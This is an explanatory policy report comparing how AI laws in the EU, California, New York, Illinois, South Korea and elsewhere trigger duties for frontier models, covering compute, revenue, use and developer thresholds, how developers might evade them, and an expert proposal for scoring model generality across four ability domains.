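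The statute requires large developers to describe in their frameworks the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the thresholds some legal force without requiring legislators to write a capability test. The threat of a penalty also gives developers a reason to write thresholds that are easy to comply with.

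California counts later training by the developer towards the total. A company that trained a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and then used 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the 10²⁶ threshold. Under SB 1047, a covered model would have become a new covered model if it was fine-tuned using more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's one-third rule gives almost the same figure, 3.3 × 10²⁵, for a model trained with exactly 10²⁶ operations.

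The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may require another law. It also expected its definitions to become outdated, so it required the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on all three. But the department's task is to keep the definition at the frontier, so an update could exempt older models, as the EU's moving standard can.

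### New York's first version and its replacement

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a different trigger. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The table compares the original act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) with the amendments (New York State Senate, *An act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

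| | First version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | No condition | Same three-part definition as California |
| Compute | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing more than $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Distilled models | Frontier models if distillation used more than $5 million of compute | No separate rule |
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
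| Release | Ban where release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The first version shows that a legislature can write a trigger for advanced models without mentioning generality. A very large virus-design model would have met that trigger but would not meet the amended one.

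As computing became cheaper, a developer would have needed a larger training run to meet the cost condition. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs more than $100 million only while a dollar buys fewer than 10¹⁸ operations.

The clause on distillation only partly closed a gap found in every other compute threshold described so far. All the duties fell on large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would therefore have produced a frontier model but had no duties. The clause would mainly have stopped a leading company from releasing a distilled version of its own model outside the rules.

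Hochul objected that the first version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act into line with California's, with some additions. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it at least every two years and share the office's costs. The filings give the state a list of companies to supervise, though the list will omit any company that wrongly believes it is exempt.

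The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new office opened its registration site on 10 November 2026 (張, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

### Federal action has not displaced the state laws

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement begins in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three similar statutes amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier model developers will operate in those states as well as nationwide.

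The federal government has tried to prevent this. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws but did not impose one before California acted. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. 張 reports that as of 4 November 2026 Congress had passed no law setting general rules for private AI systems.

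California's statute does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Both California and New York can let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted.

### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act of 2025, also translated as the Framework Act, is in force. Its 2026 Enforcement Decree sets the same figure of 10²⁶ operations, but Schwab and colleagues explain that a model must also meet two other conditions, which concern whether it is state of the art and how severe its risks are.

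Combining the conditions should produce fewer false positives than using compute alone, since a large but outdated model would not meet the second condition. It also makes coverage harder to predict for developers above the compute threshold, who have to wait for two judgments on which the authority may disagree with them. Developers below the threshold can still calculate that their models are not covered.

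Operators covered by the act must assess and manage risks. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions and found no other binding duties outside the EU to assess a model's risks before its release. The act does not name weapons or loss of control among those risks. It also does not create a channel for reporting serious incidents, although in July 2026 the government was consulting on a further notice for operators above the compute threshold.

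### One model under three sets of rules

In this example, a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trained a language model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells it in the EU, California and South Korea. The second column shows what happens if the company uses four times as much compute.

| | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Presumed to be in the upper tier | Presumed to be in the upper tier |
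| California | Outside SB 53 | Frontier model from a large developer, with full duties |
| South Korea | Fails the compute condition | Covered if it also meets the other two conditions |

For the smaller model, the company has the upper-tier duties in the EU, including evaluation, but none of SB 53's duties in California, whatever its revenue. Schwab and colleagues conclude that a model between the two thresholds falls outside the Korean class. They also note that Korean law includes a power to designate models, though it is less clear whether the authorities could use it for this one.

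New York's amended act has the same result as California's. The first version would have applied if the company had distilled the model from one of its own frontier models at a compute cost above $5 million.

The EU and California also count compute differently. The EU includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, which California's text does not mention. A developer could therefore argue that a model exceeding 10²⁶ operations by the EU's method falls below that threshold by California's.

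None of this changes what the model can do, and it may not change how the company treats it. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. One is that a company can sell an identical model everywhere and supply the EU's paperwork only to European customers. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost more than applying the measures everywhere. If the second view is right, Californians would benefit from an evaluation that their own law does not require.

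### Triggers based on use and output

Colorado's 2024 law imposes a duty of care on developers and deployers of AI systems, as Bommasani and colleagues note. As enacted, the law is triggered by a system's use in a consequential decision, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment, and it requires reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The model's training compute and breadth don't affect whether the duty applies. This trigger resembles the EU's high-risk category and, like it, misses abilities that nobody intends to sell. In 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start.

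China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, use both output and deployment as triggers. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, and exclude models that an organisation develops or uses without offering them to the public. Services capable of shaping public opinion or mobilising people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These triggers suit a government concerned with what people read and see, but they exclude even a powerful model if a company uses it only internally. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions discussions in Chinese policy circles that might lead to a compute threshold.

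Singapore's framework for generative AI defines its scope by output alone. Schwab and colleagues point out that it therefore covers a small generative tool but misses a model that displays generality without generating content. For example, it would cover a program that writes birthday rhymes but not a model that could detect fraud, read medical scans and forecast equipment failures, if that model returned only scores. Because the framework is voluntary, misclassification has little effect at present, but it would matter more if Singapore attached binding duties to the same definition.

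### The mapping of twenty jurisdictions

Rules like Singapore's are much more common than rules like California's. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models, including Japan, Brazil, India, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They left out the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched official texts for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a subject as absent only after completing a predefined search, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

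The search found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, containing 382 provisions on the four subjects. Only 85 of the provisions (22%) are in binding law that is in force. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions have none.

Of the 52 definitions the team collected, 27 define generative AI and only eight define general-purpose AI. Most definitions leave out breadth, but eleven jurisdictions have at least one that includes it. South Korea has a compute threshold but no definition based on breadth. Fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions with any definition rely on a written description, a type of output or both. Only the EU and South Korea attach duties to a measured property of the model.

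Triggers based on capability evaluations are rarer still. The team found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. None of them takes effect at a specified level of capability. Of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, six are in binding law, and only two of those six apply to the model's developer.

These counts are weak evidence against generality as a trigger. A country without a frontier developer has good reason to regulate the banks, courts and websites that use a model, since it already has authority over them, and it may not need to define the model to do so. The counts also understate some informal pressure. A Japanese expert told the team that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, although the sample contains no binding provisions from Japan. The team chose the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, so the percentages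 do not describe the world as a whole.

### Workable rules and missing results

Legislators have found compute a workable trigger for transparency, incident reporting and risk assessment requirements. They have been less willing to keep broader triggers, as New York's amendments show. This reluctance may reflect bargaining as much as evidence about risk. 張 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year, then announced their support a month after the governor signed it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the emphasis on transparency, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

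No one knows whether any of these triggers has reduced risk. California's law is less than a year old. In January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing annual summaries of the incidents reported to it, and New York's equivalent summaries begin a year later. The summaries will contain little about dangerous models below the threshold, because California encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, and companies that have never trained a frontier model have no duty to report.

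## The legal argument over what should be regulated

The laws described so far regulate models, uses and, through revenue thresholds, companies. Legal scholars disagree about which should be the main target. Generality matters most if the target is models, although some definitions of a regulated company also refer to it.

### The case against general-purpose models as a target

Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model makes a poor regulatory target because its uses have no common purpose. They contrast it with the task-specific models that companies use for hiring, lending and choosing tenants. Those models all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, and a legislature can write one set of rules for all of them. A general-purpose model can screen job applicants too, but people also use it to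 write children's stories, draft legal documents and write code. These other uses raise concerns such as unsuitable content, leaks of clients' confidential information and security flaws, which a rule against biased decisions would not address.

A rule that covers the model in all these uses has to ignore the differences between them. The remaining features are mostly technical, such as size and training compute, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". That describes the basic tier of the EU AI Act fairly well, since it mainly requires documentation and a copyright policy. It describes the upper tier less well, because providers in that tier have to look for particular dangers.

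The lack of a specific purpose also makes general-purpose models harder to test. A developer can check a credit-scoring model against past loans with known outcomes, and another evaluator with the same data should get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, so evaluators use benchmarks of broad abilities. These benchmarks are often very different from the work people give the models, and the results change with the prompt and with later training. For this reason, Wang and colleagues criticise California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could enable critical harm.

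Technical cut-offs can also be both too narrow and too broad. A compute threshold can miss a bot that spreads misinformation using little computing power, and it can cover a harmless climate model that used a great deal. But the climate example counts only against thresholds based on compute alone. The EU and California definitions also require generality, so the EU's would exclude a pure climate model whatever its compute, and California's probably would too. Here, requiring generality reduces the over-inclusion that Wang and colleagues object to.

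A footnote in their paper narrows the objection further by attributing these errors to fixed rules, which technical triggers tend to be, and not to the mention of technology as such. Under a numerical threshold, all models on the same side of the line are treated alike. A looser standard such as "significant generality" lets an authority consider the individual model, but leaves developers unsure whether the law covers them.

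Wang and colleagues draw a historical warning from farming. EU legislation on genetically modified organisms targets crops altered with recombinant DNA technology, which inserts chosen genes. In response, seed producers turned to mutagenesis, exposing plants to chemicals or radiation to obtain commercially useful traits through random genetic changes. Wang and colleagues report that the resulting crops may be at least as risky for food safety and the environment as the ones the law targets. They use the legal scholar Dan Burk's term "perverse innovations" for designs that comply with the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose.

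The comparison is a stronger argument against regulating by compute than against regulating by generality. Seed producers could stop using recombinant DNA technology and still sell improved crops. Developers can similarly replace some training compute by distilling a stronger model or by running the finished model for longer on each question. Generality, however, is part of what customers pay for. A developer could escape the definition by making its chatbot useless on most subjects, but it would lose most of its customers.

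### Three conditions for a technical trigger

Wang and colleagues would still allow technical triggers as a last resort, under three conditions:

1. Rules that address the activity or its consequences, whatever the technology, are demonstrably impractical. Nuclear regulators, for example, control materials and facilities in advance because contamination is too severe and lasting to deal with afterwards.
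2. The risk is severe and plausible, and it is attributable to the technology's existence and configuration. Image generators can produce sexual images of real people instantly, cheaply and in huge numbers, so a law might require a filter in the generator itself.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. Supporters of bans on facial recognition make this argument when they say that the damage to privacy exceeds the gains in security.

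They then accept that general-purpose models need technical regulation in advance because of the danger of catastrophic and unforeseen uses. This is a large concession, because catastrophic risk is the main reason legislators have given for rules on frontier models. The remaining disagreement is largely about how far such rules should extend beyond catastrophic risk.

None of the three conditions refers to breadth, so a specialised model would meet them as readily as a general one that posed the same danger.

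### Capabilities that every product inherits

The case for regulating models is that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, training establishes a model's capabilities and every system built on the model inherits them, but no single application makes them visible, because one model serves many purposes. An inspector checking whether a travel assistant books the right flights would learn nothing about the underlying model's abilities in virology. If a thousand companies build products on the same model, examining the model once could also replace a thousand product examinations.

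Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but the images can appear in any country where the model is available. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) similarly attributes the distinctive problems of advanced models to the models themselves, because the models' creators and users vary widely and the risks span economic sectors.

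The argument is even stronger for models whose developers publish the weights (the trained parameters), because anyone can keep a copy. The European Commission could use its recall power to make a company take down its download page, but it could not retrieve the copies already on other people's computers, so any check on such a model has to come before release.

A product does not inherit all its capabilities and risks from the underlying model, though. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that these increasingly come from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it. If a company connected a model to laboratory databases and let it work for hours on each question, the product might do things that the model alone could not do in testing. Testing the model therefore gives some idea of what its products can do, but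 does not set an upper limit.

The analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, raises a practical objection. He advises countries without a frontier developer to concentrate on deployment, because they have little power over American companies and the US government resists foreign rules. His argument concerns what those governments can enforce. A dangerous ability could still originate in training even if Kenya or Chile cannot regulate it there.

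### A biased hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applicants, then interviews 10% of the women and 20% of the men. An investigator needs the applications, the job requirements and the cut-off score to find out whether the gap is discriminatory. The employer has all of this information, while the model's developer has none of it. The employer can also rewrite the model's instructions, have staff review the rankings or stop using the tool.

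A spreadsheet formula could produce the same gap, so the model's breadth and training compute are irrelevant, as they are under the EU's high-risk rules.

A defender of model-level rules might reply that the bias could come from the model. If 500 employers use the same model, all 500 inherit its bias, and the developer could correct it most cheaply. But the developer would have to decide what counts as fair for every job and country. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. Inviting men and women at equal rates, for example, may require making more mistakes about one group than the other. The developer can usefully tell employers what it knows about the model's biases, but it cannot decide which definition applies to a vacancy it has never seen.

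For hiring, an AI system's use is a better trigger for regulation than its technical properties, because an identifiable party makes the decision and can detect and correct the harm where it occurs. A technical trigger would also fail Wang and colleagues' first condition, since a legislature can prohibit discrimination in hiring without mentioning AI.

Rules on use can also be burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems making decisions with a material effect on access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that the bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the post. Their example involves a small business, which they say the bill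 would have exempted as a user, but a larger employer would have faced the same question.

A narrower definition, limited to the final choice of whom to hire, would exclude the advertisement. It would also give employers an easy excuse, since most could say that a manager makes that choice and uses the software only for advice.

### A model that helps design a pathogen

In the second case, a user asks a model for help making a virus more dangerous, and the model provides it. This user would ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime, but prosecuting the user after a pandemic would be too late to prevent the harm. The company that provided the product may have built a tutoring service and not known that the underlying model had this ability.

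This argument depends on the premise that nobody at the point of use is both willing and able to prevent the harm in time. If so, someone has to act earlier, and the developer is the obvious candidate. Wang and colleagues' first two conditions are then plausibly met, and the third depends on how burdensome the duty is.

The effect of a rule on models also depends on the other obstacles an attacker faces. Wang and colleagues suggest that regulators trace the whole "risk chain". In their biological example, an attacker starts with a malicious intention and an idea, turns the idea into genetic data and then into a live organism, and finally grows, tests and disperses it. A person with a design still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Governments can screen orders for hazardous biological materials, license researchers and secure laboratories, and these measures work whether the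 design came from a chatbot, a specialist program or a textbook.

AI could weaken those barriers by combining steps, finding routes that use uncontrolled materials, or making the work faster and cheaper. Wang and colleagues think the physical barriers would probably survive wider access to biological knowledge, while barriers that depend on keeping knowledge scarce would not. A model-level rule adds less when the physical barriers are stronger. Ball, in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Wiblin, also favoured several imperfect defences, including monitoring by AI companies, checks by DNA synthesis firms, and faster vaccine production.

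The pathogen case supports regulating models, but it does not by itself support using generality to choose which ones, because every premise could be true of a biology model that cannot write a sentence. Generality would help with that choice only if general models were more likely to have the relevant ability, which is an empirical question rather than a legal one.

Breadth also affects how regulators can identify dangerous models. The danger of a narrow virus-design tool is clear from its purpose, so a legislature could name that type of model in a statute, much as the American executive order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Regulators can't tell from a general assistant's purpose whether it can do virology, which gives them a reason to examine its abilities rather than rely on its description.

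The two cases support Curl and Rozenshtein's advice to identify the harm first and then the party best placed to prevent it. Curl and Rozenshtein add that interventions further upstream, closer to the chips and the models, are less precise. That would be hard to justify in hiring, where a more precise tool exists, but it is easier to accept for pathogens, where the more precise tool takes effect only after the damage is done.

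### Regulating the developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the developer itself the main trigger for rules on frontier AI. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They leave task-specific systems, such as those that process insurance claims, to other rules.

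They argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy could steal a secret training method, an insider could sabotage a company's security, or managers could quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a reckless release. Dangers can also come from using models together. A developer might have a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has it. Testing each model separately might reveal little cause for alarm, even though someone could combine them to do what neither makes possible alone.

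Ball and Ramakrishnan's main analogy compares AI developers to banks. Supervisors watch the bank itself because a failure inside it can turn a safe financial product into a dangerous one overnight. Drug regulators approve each product instead, because a medicine rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan see AI developers as closer to banks because developers constantly change their models and the systems around them. Supervising the company would also avoid having to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The developer could report on all its models at regular intervals, and again before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

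Even this trigger depends on generality, because the sample statute counts only spending on research that aims to produce models capable of "a wide range of intellectual tasks". A company that spent $2 billion solely on virus-design models could fall outside it. The condition applies to the research programme rather than the finished model, so internal plans and budgets can serve as evidence, but someone still has to decide what counts as a wide range.

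The proposal's larger weakness is that it misses small developers. Bommasani and colleagues had raised the same objection to measures such as headcount, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also warned that ordinary measures of size would cover big companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI research avoids that problem. Arnold and Bernardo had also preferred compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer.

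Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if highly dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer for regulating those models. Their argument therefore depends on concentration, because supervising a handful of companies can deal with the pathogen case only while nobody else can build such a model. Supervising them does very little about the hiring tool, whose harm depends on how thousands of employers use it.

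Legislators and officials have taken up parts of the idea. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a hybrid, in which training one model with 10²⁶ FLOP would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. California's SB 53 is similar in that it attaches some duties to the company's conduct. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill with no compute threshold, which covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. In 2026, Lawfare reported that the federal executive branch was considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, and set out a design in which the organisation's rules would bind every frontier developer.

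### How developers could avoid each target

A company may try to avoid a rule on use by relabelling its product. For example, the provider of software that ranks job applicants could sell it in the EU as a document organiser, because the AI Act's high-risk category depends on the purpose the provider states. Article 25 of the Act partly addresses this by treating a business that changes a system's purpose as its provider. An employer that used the organiser to rank applicants would then take on the provider's duties, even though it may know nothing about how the software works.

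Rules that target a technology encourage developers to redesign it, as with the crops, or sometimes only to change their bookkeeping. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that a compute count that leaves out repeated computations and abandoned branches of training would let developers hide substantial parts of their work. The Commission's guidelines, which came later, do leave out failed experiments. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient architecture, then uses that architecture to train an equally capable successor below the threshold. The law would have to specify whether the first model's regulatory status also applies to the successor.

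Generality is harder to design away, but a company could do it by replacing one broad model with twenty specialised ones and adding software that sends each request to the right one. Customers would have a general product, but possibly none of the models inside it would count as general-purpose. Avoiding the rules for general-purpose models this way would be expensive, because the company would have to train and maintain twenty models.

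A company could try to avoid a threshold on developers by splitting up. One that spends $1.8 billion a year on AI research could divide the work between two subsidiaries at $900 million each, both below the $1 billion line. American law has long had ways to deal with this. Banking regulators look for common control, and under labour law nominally separate firms can be treated as one enterprise. California's law already counts affiliates' revenue, as Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* explains. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to split would be easy to notice.

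A developer would also have trouble understating its spending. Ball told Wiblin that research costs are tax-deductible, so companies track them carefully and tend to overstate them. A developer that reported $900 million to its AI regulator and $1.8 billion to the tax authority would have to explain the difference. This safeguard is weaker for a foreign developer that pays its taxes elsewhere.

A California Assembly committee added a revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups. It was first set at $100 million and ended up at $500 million. *More on SB 53* objects that such thresholds distort markets by imposing different costs on companies engaged in the same activity, and that they create cliff effects. For instance, a company with $495 million in revenue might postpone a $10 million contract until January to stay below the threshold.

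### Matching and combining thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to begin with a rule's purpose and choose a threshold that matches it. The table summarises their comparison of four types of threshold.

| What the threshold measures | Example | Purpose it suits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Sparing small companies | Small developers can build risky models |
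| The cost of development | Training compute | A cheap first screening | Says little about how people will use the model |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Preventing misuse of a dangerous ability | Experts must agree on which tests to trust |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Limiting harm from wide adoption | The developer of an open model may not know its users |

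By this reasoning, a law about pathogens should ideally depend on tests of biological ability, with generality used only as a substitute until those tests are good enough. Bommasani and colleagues reject any single threshold for all purposes and say that compute should not be used alone. They also want regulators to be able to replace a measure as well as adjust its threshold, because a better compute threshold will not help if compute stops being informative.

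Arnold and Bernardo, commenting on a draft, recommended pairing compute with capability tests, much as Heim and Koessler had proposed using compute as a first filter. They also suggested adding resistance to circumvention as a criterion for choosing a threshold. The final version kept only its original three criteria: when a quantity becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it.

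How easily a developer can evade a law depends heavily on how the law combines its conditions. Suppose a developer has a one-in-five chance of evading each of two conditions, and the chances are independent. If the law applies only when both conditions are met, the developer needs to evade just one, and the probability of escaping is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If either condition is enough for the law to apply, the developer has to evade both, and the probability falls to 0.2², or 4%. The second design also produces more false positives. South Korea's three conditions must all be met, as must California's sequence of conditions. The EU mixes the two designs, since either compute or a decision by the Commission can put a model in the upper tier, but only if the model is general-purpose.

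The order of the conditions also matters. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal standards body define the frontier by capabilities relevant to the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applies only once a dangerous property is discovered, developers have a reason not to look for one. Using compute or spending as the first filter avoids this problem because the duty to test applies before anyone knows the results. Developers could still gain by testing badly.

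## Measuring generality and general capability with tests

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models by their generality and their capabilities but doesn't say how to measure either. To fill that gap, the Commission's Joint Research Centre assembled 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025, and it announced six studies by them in October 2025. One proposes a test of generality for the Act's lower tier, and another proposes a test of high-impact capabilities for the upper tier. Both are the experts' own proposals, and their publication doesn't mean the Commission has adopted them.

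### Four domains of ability

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, measure a few broad abilities that most intellectual tasks draw on, instead of counting tasks. They call a model general if it is competent across these abilities. This reduces the problem of deciding how finely to divide tasks, but somebody still has to choose the abilities.

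They started from a list of 14, which earlier researchers had adapted from a standard theory of human intelligence. To limit the work for developers, they kept four:

- attention and search, which means finding the relevant items in a stream of information
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

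The test covers four abilities and leaves out ten others, including planning, navigation, social reasoning and physical movement. Its designers regard the four as a minimum and accept that a different selection would be defensible. Knowledge of particular subjects is not one of the four, so a model that knew no chemistry could still score well if few of the questions required it.

Before testing, the evaluator has to decide what to test. Tools such as a calculator or web search add abilities, so every model should have the same tools. The evaluator then excludes any model that cannot take instructions for varied tasks, whether as text, speech or a few worked examples. This would probably rule out the hypothetical virus-designing model described in the first section.

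### Rating questions and measuring ability

An ordinary benchmark score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as on the model's ability. Burden and colleagues therefore recommend ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a procedure that separates the two and that all four of them helped to develop. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* later published the work.

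The first step is to rate each question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover thinking abilities, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it is. In a classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As are Bs might instead rate 4 for logic and 0 for understanding other minds.

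Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and examples of each level. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a common rating for each. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. There are no true levels to check either set of ratings against.

The second step is to run a model on the rated questions and analyze its results one scale at a time. To measure logical reasoning at level 3, for example, the evaluator keeps only questions that rate 3 for logic and no higher than 3 on any other scale. If the model fails them, the cause is more likely to be weak logic than a lack of, say, legal knowledge.

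The evaluator then calculates the share of correct answers at each level and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, a model has an ability of 4.0 if it answers 94% of questions correctly at level 2, 80% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the hardest of these questions 500 times would bring its average score below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Testing other models does not change its ability either. That would be useful for a legal threshold, because a model's status would not depend on its competitors' scores.

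The ratings also help predict results on new questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical program on the ratings and on each model's past answers. They then tested it on pairs of questions, one that the model had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong. On familiar kinds of task, the program gave the correctly answered question a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for kinds of task the program had not seen and 75% for entirely new benchmarks.

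Burden and colleagues also propose tying the levels to human performance, so that one person in 1,000 could solve a question at level 3 and one in 100,000 could solve a question at level 5. Because an evaluator would need to test about 100,000 people to expect a single success at level 5, the researchers suggest extrapolating from easier questions. The model scores they report do not include this calibration, so a score of 4.0 does not yet correspond to any particular level of human ability.

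### Combining the domains

A model ends up with a score in each domain, and the regulator needs a yes or no. One option is to average the scores and apply a cut-off. Three kinds of average are available, and they treat weaknesses differently. For a model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2:

| Average | Calculation | Result | Passes at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (5 + 5 + 5 + 2) / 4 | 4.25 | Yes |
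| Geometric mean | (5 × 5 × 5 × 2)^(1/4) | 3.98 | No |
| Harmonic mean | 4 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/2) | 3.64 | No |

The other option is to count the domains in which the model reaches the cut-off. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring three of the four as one possibility. This model would pass that rule but fail one that required all four. Passing brings legal duties, so a stricter rule exempts more models. With the harmonic mean, a developer could avoid those duties by leaving one serious weakness in an otherwise excellent model.

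The choice of average made little difference to the results for the 15 language models that Burden and colleagues examined. The three results for each model were mostly within 0.1 of one another because the models' abilities were fairly even across the domains. They therefore consider the arithmetic mean, the simplest of the three averages, a reasonable choice.

### Fifteen models and a cut-off of 4.0

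The cut-off matters much more than the average. Eight of the 15 models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. Burden and colleagues decline to set a cut-off, but they say 4.0 matches regulatory expectations and captures what experts would intuitively call general-purpose. Their scores, some of which appear in the table, make that doubtful.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Passes at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
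| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 | No |

Burden and colleagues' text gives GPT-4o as an example of a model that qualifies at 4.0, but in their table it scores 3.90 on the arithmetic mean and lower on the other two means.

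The Llama result would have larger consequences. Llama 3.1 405B would fall outside Chapter V because it would not count as general-purpose, although its training compute puts it in the upper tier. A model with about 29 times fewer parameters would count as general-purpose.

The smaller model learned from the outputs of R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Zhou and colleagues found that this kind of training mainly improves reasoning, abstraction and social understanding, while knowledge depends mostly on a model's size. Because the framework scores reasoning but not knowledge, it favours small reasoning models over large models with broad knowledge.

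A cut-off of 4.0 is also hard to reconcile with the Act. Llama 3.2 1B has the billion parameters that recital 98 links to significant generality, but it would qualify only if the cut-off were 1.61 or lower. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model that first powered ChatGPT, would also fall short of 4.0, although people used ChatGPT to write letters, translate and program.

The framework produces these results because its scales mostly measure how difficult a question a model can handle, which is closer to general capability than to breadth. A low cut-off applied in every domain would better match the Act's "wide range of distinct tasks" and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' view that a weak model can be very general. GPT-3.5 Turbo would probably pass a cut-off of 2.0, since its three averages are all close to 2.3.

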